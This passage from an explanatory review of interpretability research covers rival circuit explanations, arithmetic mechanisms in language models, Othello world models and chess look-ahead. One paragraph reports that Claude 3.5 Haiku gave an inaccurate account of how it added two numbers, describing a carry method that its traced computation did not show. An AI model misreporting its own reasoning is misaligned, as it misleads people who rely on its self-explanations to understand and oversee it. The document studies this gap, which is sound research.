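In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But repeated searches within the same band often found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet those circuits worked equally well on each other's test prompts. Differences between the circuit diagrams therefore don't establish on their own that the models had special mechanisms for rare words.

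Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one condition also helped with the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one, and measured how much accuracy improved on each kind of prompt. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81 per cent as large as on the connections' own condition in the smallest model, and 97 per cent as large in the largest. The remaining advantage on their own condition, two or three percentage points, almost vanished when the researchers ablated with zeros, but that method also left the larger models barely able to do the task.

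The connections common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, achieving only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model except the smallest. The result also depends on which connections researchers keep. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, instead of only those the search had selected, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points.

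The same procedure gave a very different result for the six small transformers that used separate mechanisms for copying and for recalling memorised pairs. Connections specific to one mechanism did not help with the other task. Circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same task, where 1 means identical. The failure to find specialised circuits for rare words is therefore some evidence against such circuits, though these tests could still have missed a difference inside individual components.

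All 75 circuits also passed the removal test, as the model's accuracy never exceeded 0.44 per cent when any one of them was removed. A circuit can pass this test without being unique. If every circuit contains some connections the model needs, removing any circuit will destroy the behaviour, however much the circuits' other connections differ.

### When separate neurons can change the same answer

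Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions suggests a simpler reason why different neurons can have the same effect. Each group had only 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of it. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to produce that preference.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it from simple arithmetic. Suppose the 12 neurons work the same way in every case, and each can reduce the lead by one point. Overturning a lead of 3.5 takes four neurons, and 12 neurons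 can form three separate groups of four. Overturning a lead of 6.5 takes seven, and any two groups of seven must share at least two neurons.

### A dispute about rearrangements

These rival explanations came from deliberate searches, but in 2023 two teams studying the same kind of network reached conflicting explanations without trying to. The network receives two rearrangements of, say, five cards and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Five cards have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call such a set, together with its rule for combining members, a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

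Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. One way to do this is with a five-by-five grid that has a 1 in column $i$, row $j$ if the card in position $i$ moves to position $j$, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network uses more compact matrices $\rho$ that multiply in the same way, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

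$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ reverses $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the correct $c$, because $c^{-1}$ then exactly undoes the combination of $a$ and $b$. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication in such networks, except in a very simple case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, individual neurons test conditions such as whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first rearrangement moves that card to a middle position, and the second moves a card from some middle position to position 5. The condition holds if the two middle positions are the same. The neuron assigns each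 middle position a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). It takes the number for the position the card moves to and subtracts the number for the position that leads to 5, so the result is zero only if the positions match. A positive result counts against every answer that puts the card in position 5, and other neurons with reversed signs do the same for negative results. The rearrangements that take the card from 1 to 5 form a set called a coset. There are 25 such sets, and knowing which of them contain the answer is enough to identify it.

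These accounts are more similar than they seem. For one set of four-by-four matrices that the networks often learn, the trace equals the number of cards that $c$ puts in the same place as the correct answer, minus one. The number of cosets that $c$ shares with the correct answer is always one more than this trace. Chughtai and colleagues had cited the match between traces and the network's scores as evidence for matrix multiplication, but the scores of a network that counted shared cosets would match the traces too.

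Stander and colleagues also reported evidence that the matrix account did not predict. The values of over 99 per cent of neurons clustered by coset. The coset account predicts that reversing the signs of both numbers that a neuron adds will do no harm, since they would still cancel in the right cases, but that reversing only one will ruin performance. Accuracy was 100 per cent after reversing both and zero after reversing only one. Making neurons respond equally to positive and negative totals increased the network's confidence in the right answers.

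This looks like strong evidence for cosets. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results went in the same direction. (This is not the team that debated illusory subspaces with Makelov and colleagues.)

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that incorporates much of both. In the four-dimensional case, the matrices move five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, as rearrangements move cards, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This explains why a neuron's weights come from a single set of matrices and why they take only a few values, one per coset. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights for either input have this structure exactly when they have both properties. The earlier teams had each found a real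 property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication itself unexplained. The coset account allowed many sets of numbers that cancel in the right cases, including some that would also nearly cancel in the wrong ones.

The new account also explains why the networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common set can work with five vectors, while the other needs at least ten. Each ordered pair of vectors requires one neuron, so the more common set can work with 25 neurons instead of at least 100.

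### Grading an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts by trying to use them in proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The aim is to prove that a network answers correctly on at least a certain percentage of all possible inputs. We can always do this by running the network on every input, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

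Testing a network on every two-digit addition problem means checking 8,100 sums. If a hypothetical network used the school algorithm exactly, checking 262 column sums would be enough: 100 pairs of last digits, and 81 pairs of tens digits, each with and without a carry. A lookup table would still need all 8,100 checks, because any entry could be wrong without affecting the others.

Real networks never follow an explanation exactly, so the proof can't assume that they do. Wu and colleagues construct an idealised network that does follow it, and calculate how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network. They then calculate how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is larger than the most these differences could reduce it by, the real network must also give the right answer. A poor explanation allows larger differences between the two networks, so it weakens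 the guarantee but can't make it false. An explanation is better if it gives a shorter proof, or if the accuracy it guarantees is closer to the network's real accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to.

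| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9 |
| Treats attention and copying separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Relies on more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |

Treating attention and copying separately makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more, because the proof has to assume that the parts the explanation leaves out combine in the worst possible way, even if they hardly matter in practice. Gross and colleagues regard the build-up of these small errors as a major obstacle to such proofs.

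For 100 networks trained on the five-card task, running the network on every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof based on Wu and colleagues' vector account took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. The proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. In many of the networks where the vector proof failed, Wu and colleagues found departures from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors. All the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the departures.

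A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since a less pessimistic proof might have succeeded. The coset account, for example, is partly right but scored zero. A short proof with a tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation because it covers every input, although a rival explanation could give an equally good proof.

### Which disagreements matter?

One could reply that these rival explanations often describe the same mechanism in different ways. That was roughly true of the card dispute, but the reply is less convincing for exclusive-or, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. When a neuron adds its inputs, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true but partial descriptions of it. But if later neurons use it as an "or" in one explanation and as an "and" in another, the two explanations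 conflict. If later neurons respond differently to sums of 0, 1 and 2, both explanations are wrong.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic response that an explanation need not be unique if it helps us predict and control the network. This is reasonable if we specify what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour has to know every route that can produce it, so a faithful circuit containing only one route would not be enough. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to two-digit sums can use the school algorithm or the last-digit and size rules equally well.

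Researchers who want a single explanation could set stricter requirements for it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving out any component. These requirements would probably rule out many of the labellings for exclusive-or, since a label that treats activations of 1 and 2 as the same is wrong if later neurons treat them differently. But they might never leave exactly one explanation. Classical mechanics, for comparison, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

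We can choose between a rich and a minimal explanation without narrowing the candidates to one, as long as the remaining explanations agree on how far the capacity extends, as they do in these three cases. The circuits for common and rare words include different connections but do the same thing. In all 45,702 explanations of the exclusive-or network, it computes exclusive-or for all four possible inputs. The matrix, coset and vector accounts all describe methods that work for any two rearrangements of five cards.

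The disagreement matters if the remaining explanations make different predictions for untested inputs, or if the rich explanation depends on a particular internal variable. Suppose a neuron in a faithful circuit for two-digit addition adds the last digits. We could label it as the school algorithm's carry, by treating values above 9.5 as a carry, or as the last-digit rule's total. Unlike the labels "or" and "and", these labels belong to methods that differ on longer numbers. A smaller circuit, or one that is more faithful on the same sums, would not show which label is right. Copying the neuron's value from one sum into another might show this, as might testing the network on a longer sum such as 147 + 238.

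## Do language models calculate, or combine shortcuts?

Addition is useful for comparing explanations because researchers know exactly what the right algorithm is. Two teams studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and Pythia-6.9B, and reached opposite conclusions. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add with a bag of heuristics, using neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that the models use the clock algorithm, already known from small networks trained only on modular addition.

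### Neurons that detect patterns

Nikankin and colleagues gave four models arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. They used activation patching to find the components that affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured using the correct answer's logit.

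About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 3,200 for each operation, were enough. To see what a neuron did, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those answers. Others responded when a number left a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when both numbers were the same.

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to such rules. For a rule that covered 500 problems, for example, the procedure took the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active (or contributed most to the right answer) and counted how many the rule covered. A neuron matched a rule if the overlap was at least 60 per cent, and 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

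The large number of possible rules makes the 91 per cent figure less impressive. Remainders alone supply 83 possible conditions for each of the first number, the second number and the result. The figure shows that most of these neurons have a pattern people can describe, but showing that the model depends on that pattern requires an intervention.

Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they silenced all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and it generally fell less on other problems. In the second, they identified the rules that applied to a particular problem and silenced the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer this way reduced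 accuracy almost to zero.

These are good results, but they show only that the neurons are necessary. Neither experiment tested whether the model could still do arithmetic if the rules replaced the neurons. The 96 per cent measures how well the researchers found the right components, not how much of the model's accuracy the rules explain.

Llama3-8B's mistakes seem to come from imprecise rules rather than missing ones. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. If the heuristics worked like a lookup table with gaps, we would expect wrong answers where few rules applied.

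In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually from training step 23,000, the earliest point studied, rather than suddenly replacing another mechanism. Disabling them sharply reduced accuracy at every stage that the researchers checked.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent a single number. In GPT-J, activations for different numbers varied in regular cycles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changed roughly in line with the number's size. Adding a period of 100, they modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

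$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\big]\quad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

where the matrix $C$ comes from fitting the formula to the data. On the circle with period 10, the number 47 is at the same point as 7 and 97, so that circle gives the last digit. On the circle with period 100, 47 lies between 46 and 48, so that circle gives the rough size. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

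To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix formula's approximation of the activation for the right number. They measured how much this raised the right answer's logit, and compared the helix with other ways of approximating the activation.

| Replacement for the first number's activation | Largest rise in the right answer's logit at any layer |
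|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the real helix's success. The real helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and removing it from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations altogether. Few representations have passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity with such a good control. However, the helix isn't a complete account of how GPT-J represents numbers, because it did worse than the nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

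The activations at the "=" sign fit a helix for the sum, $a+b$. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to this position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the inputs to the most important 1 per cent of neurons as sums of cosines. When they replaced the real inputs with these calculated values, the model did about 75 per cent as well. The heuristics had not been through this kind of replacement test.

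But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$, which is the step that the clock algorithm describes. They suspect that the network multiplies sines and cosines, as the clock does, but a network could also get from the same input helices to the same output helix with the pizza algorithm or a table of digit pairs. The evidence for the helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the clock. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum fitted less well, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

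When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly ten too low 45.7 per cent of the time and exactly ten too high 27.9 per cent of the time. Forgotten carries can't explain these errors, even though they would make an answer ten too low, because the errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to ten or more. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer have the next-highest logits.

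### A rough size and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two then combine. These paths closely resemble the invented pair of rules in the first section.

In one traced path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for a sum of about 92. In a second path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Like a child, the network needs a small addition table for the last digits, but the traced paths show no sign of a carry.

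The researchers tested these paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the one for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate path supplies the rough size, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two paths are separable than that this reasoning explains the particular digits. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the model could perform a carry that the trace doesn't show.

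### Do the findings conflict?

A neuron can be a heuristic and part of a trigonometric method at once. Suppose a neuron's input is

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a+b-5)$$

This equals 1 if the sum ends in 5, and 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.9, it detects sums ending in 5. Another neuron might have the input

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{100}(a+b-92)$$

and fire only above 0.95. It would then detect sums within five of 92 (or of 192, which the helix's straight line could help to exclude). Only 95 satisfies both. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the first neuron as a pattern heuristic, their term for a rule about particular digits of a number, and the second as a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that both read from the helix.

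The straight line alone would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. A rough estimate needs something like a last-digit path to correct it, which may be why such different methods found the same combination.

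Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from describing different parts of the same process, but some of it remains. One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B responds in subtraction when the two numbers are equal, which depends on $a-b$, but the cosine formula for neurons contains only $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Another responds when the result is divisible by 8, but the helix has no circle with that period. The helix is therefore probably only part of how the Llama models do arithmetic. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's expectation that general mechanisms work alongside heuristics instead of replacing them.

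The two teams also disagree about whether the middle step is a single operation or many separate rules, but even this may be a matter of degree. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Yip and colleagues on pizza networks, whose neurons together carry out numerical integration. This method approximates a smooth function by adding up many small pieces, so someone who classified the neurons one by one would see those pieces but could easily miss the function they form together.

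### A test that would separate them

Longer numbers are the obvious test, but the results are hard to interpret. All three investigations used numbers short enough to fit in a single token. If Llama3-8B failed on numbers in the millions, it might be because it couldn't combine the tokens, which neither account tries to explain. GPT-J does seem to show narrow rules failing outside their range, since it got 80.5 per cent of sums right with numbers up to 99 and only 23 per cent with numbers up to 300. But the first figure comes from a prompt with an added instruction, which improved accuracy considerably. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so a rotation learned on two-digit numbers might also fail on them. Llama3-8B scored 97 per cent with numbers up to 300.

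Silencing one neuron doesn't show whether it is an independent rule or one piece of a smooth function either. If the neuron responds most to sums ending in 5, silencing it will affect those sums most in both cases.

A better test would be to move the first number's position on its circle by part of a step. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so a researcher could move the first number by 18 degrees, from 7 to halfway towards 8, and measure how far the sum moves on its own circle. If the network rotates, the sum should also move by 18 degrees, whatever the second number is. If it uses independent rules for pairs of whole digits, the sum might jump for some second numbers and hardly move for others. A table that blended neighbouring entries smoothly would also pass, but it would be doing much the same thing as rotating.

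*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* ran a coarser test in 2026 on models that had learned modular arithmetic from synthetic data. It found that five periodic components were both necessary and sufficient in these models. This confirms that the components matter but doesn't show which operation combines them.

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition on olympiad-level mathematics. Each entry is given a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and must predict from the model's internals whether the model would still be right after the change. In a preliminary trial on an eight-billion-weight model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for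 guessing. The probe's score varied by 7.5 points, so it was barely better than guessing. The confidence score is more promising, but it isn't evidence about mechanism, because a model can be confident in an answer it reached by a shortcut.

### General heuristics and a mistaken explanation

Heuristics can apply in different contexts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also responds in astronomical tables and academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

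The feature is only one entry in an addition table, but the model uses it even where the text contains no explicit sum. Claude's addition heuristics are therefore not limited to familiar exercises. This evidence doesn't show that Claude can add longer numbers, though. How general a mechanism is can depend on whether we vary the setting or the size of the numbers.

Claude's own explanation would not have revealed how it did the addition. When asked how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The method Claude described also gives 95, so checking it against the answer would not show that Claude had used a different one. A researcher who believed the explanation might have looked for a carry, and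 with a flexible enough alignment map could have found a spurious one, like the one in Llama.

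## Do models track the state of a game or plan ahead?

In some tasks, the right output depends on something the text doesn't state, such as where the pieces stand after 30 moves of a game or which word will end a line of verse. A rich explanation is that the model tracks the position or plans the word in advance, while a minimal one is that it relies on rules about the text so far. Board games suit this question because researchers can compute the true position after every move and compare it with what they find inside the network.

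### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are full at the start. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times after it is placed.

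*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, and nothing in the data described the board, the colours or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

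The simplest minimal explanation is that Othello-GPT had memorised games. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so a list of games can't explain its success. The network might still have relied on what they call "surface statistics", correlations between moves that don't involve a board.

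They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Small MLP probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network and 25.4 per cent on the untrained one, so training had clearly made the board easier to decode.

To test whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

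These results are hard to explain with surface statistics, because the list of moves was the same before and after the edit, and no training game could have contained the impossible boards. The main weakness is that a flexible probe guided the edits. The work on alignment maps showed that flexible tools can create a connection that the network doesn't normally use.

### Mine and yours

Relabelling the discs removed much of this worry. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for probes trained on colour.

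The colours were hard to read because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn. A disc is black in either of two cases:

$$(\text{mine and black to move})\ \text{or}\ (\text{yours and white to move})$$

A piece's colour is a form of exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. If a network encodes these two facts along separate directions, an MLP probe can combine them to get the colour, but a linear probe cannot. The earlier failure of linear probes therefore reflected the choice of colour as the target as much as it reflected the network.

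The new labels also let Nanda and colleagues use a much simpler edit. They turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. The simpler edit is better evidence that the network's predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, because a fixed direction gives researchers far less freedom to create an effect than an optimiser does.

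### Many small rules

The results so far don't show how the network computes the state of the board. A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer can't do that for a whole game. When an early layer processes the latest move, it can't use the board that a later layer computed for the previous move, so each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and games last up to 60 moves.

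In 2024, researchers on a training programme led by Nanda studied individual neurons in Othello-GPT and came to suspect that it used many local rules. One neuron responded when a player had just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already had discs on them. It then pushed the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule was only approximate, since the neuron also fired when B4 or C4 belonged to the other player, and later layers had to correct the mistake. The rule also applied only to this part of the board, whereas a general rule about trapping discs would work anywhere.

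The network seemed to choose legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make a move to some particular square legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these arrangements for a single square almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. We might expect such a small effect if many neurons contribute to the same move. The researchers couldn't rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside these rules, and their report was interim.

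If they are right, many of Othello-GPT's heuristics compute an internal representation of the board, which the network then uses to predict legal moves. Asking whether it uses surface statistics or a world model is therefore a poor question. The edits are evidence that it doesn't rely on rules that go directly from past moves to legal ones, and the neurons are evidence that it doesn't update the board with a single general procedure.

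The direct rules may still play some role. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler rule could identify many of the legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half of games, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The best remaining version of the minimal explanation is therefore that shortcuts supply many late moves and the board representation refines them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board from an Othello network with only one layer, so a readable board apparently doesn't require a long chain of reasoning about the game.

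### Seven more networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. At the single-move error rate, less than 0.2 per cent of pairs would contain an illegal move, so something about producing a pair made the models much less reliable.

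To avoid the weaknesses of probes, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that turned one model's activations into another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies provided.

It is hard to agree, because their method compares models with each other, not with the board. A high score could mean that the models share a record of which squares are full, or the same set of shortcuts. The models were also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose illegal moves roughly a quarter to a third of the time, so they can't have shared both an accurate board and a reliable way of using it. Li and Nanda's edits remain the stronger evidence, because they test whether the model's internal board affects its moves.

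### Taxi routes and orbits

Vafa and colleagues have produced the best-known evidence that models can perform well without accurately tracking state. In 2024 they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, as they would if they had learned a street map. However, they often treated two routes to the same junction differently, which a model with a coherent map should not do, since the same onward routes are available from there. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist. Forcing the models to make detours also caused many of their routes to fail.

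This test makes one meaning of "world model" precise. Let $B(s)$ be the network's internal state after a sequence $s$ of moves or turns. If it tracks the world, there should be an update rule $U$ such that, for any next move $m$,

$$B(s\,m)=U\big(B(s),m\big)$$

If a network tracks the state of a game, two move sequences that lead to the same position should put it in the same internal state, at least in the ways that matter for what comes next. A network can predict legal moves very well and still fail this requirement for some sequences, because a typical test set contains few of them.

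In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained on planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. The model predicted orbits accurately, so they trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet. A model that already used something like Newton's laws should need only a few examples to get the other forces right. Instead, the best formula they could fit to its predictions was a nonsensical force law.

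A minimal rival is easy to construct for the special case of a circular orbit. If $x_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and the planet moves through an angle $\theta$ in each time step, then

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;x_t-x_{t-1}$$

This rule predicts every future position exactly without referring to mass, force or gravity, but it would not work for a comet on a long, thin orbit. A network with many such rules could predict familiar orbits well and still be unable to answer questions about forces.

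The failure wasn't due to missing information, because three successive positions are enough to estimate the planet's acceleration, from $x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}$, and the force is the acceleration times the planet's mass. A suitable probe might therefore recover the acceleration from a network's activations even if the network never used it.

A failed transfer test is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. A network trained further on a small set of examples could learn an easier correlation, as BERT did when McCoy and colleagues retrained it on their sentence templates. It might also use forces internally but fail to connect them to the new output. Defenders of the rich explanation would then have to find the forces inside the network and show that changing them changes the predicted orbit, as the Othello researchers did with the board.

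### Can a model have a world model and fail to transfer it?

Researchers can decode the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing that representation changes the model's moves. But if the model computes the board with rules tied to particular squares, those rules would not work on a board of 100 squares, where a person who knew how to trap discs could start playing at once. In that case, the decoding and editing results would be excellent evidence that the model represents the current position, but no evidence that it has a general grasp of the game.

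Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "world model". Yuan and Søgaard use it for a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. Li and colleagues meant an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences, which for Othello would include the rules for updating the board. Vafa and colleagues look at how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information. Othello-GPT does very well by the first standard and less clearly by the second, and the edits provide little evidence about the third. Beckmann and Queloz treat Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates its representation of a changing world, which seems right if the claim is about the position on a standard board.

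A clearer description would state what the network represents, which outputs depend on that representation and how far it carries over to new tasks. Accurate predictions would be enough for a company that only wanted to use the orbit model on familiar orbits, but planning a journey to a new planet would require a model much closer to Newton's laws.

### Looking ahead in chess

Planning, unlike tracking a position, involves states that don't exist yet. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose neural network can propose a move in one pass, without trying out any moves on a board. A minimal explanation of its skill is that it recognises patterns. It would then give up a queen because similar sacrifices have worked in similar positions. A richer explanation is that it works out the opponent's reply and its own move after that.

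Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested these explanations on puzzles that have a single best line of play and are difficult to solve without thinking ahead. The network is a transformer that treats each square like a token, so the researchers could patch activations one square at a time. Patching the squares to which pieces would move later in the solution had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. They also ablated attention heads, and found correlational evidence that the network represented the best future moves. They conclude that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions.

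A sceptic can point out that the square where a piece will deliver checkmate in two moves' time is usually important already. It may be next to the king and badly defended, so a pattern recogniser would attend to it anyway. This is the best remaining version of the minimal explanation, and the choice of puzzles doesn't rule it out. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe Leela's algorithm precisely and that they followed only one line of play. They didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what search normally means.

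Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different distances, and that it considers more than one line of play. This makes the sceptic's explanation less plausible, because a square's present importance is a poor guide to what will happen there in seven moves. But Cruz also found that the behaviour depended heavily on the position, so we can't assume that Leela looks ahead whenever it plays well.

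Leela may also look ahead and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to "forgotten puzzles", where the right move ends up with only a residual probability. It concludes that look-ahead works normally in these cases but learned preferences override it. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks look-ahead.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

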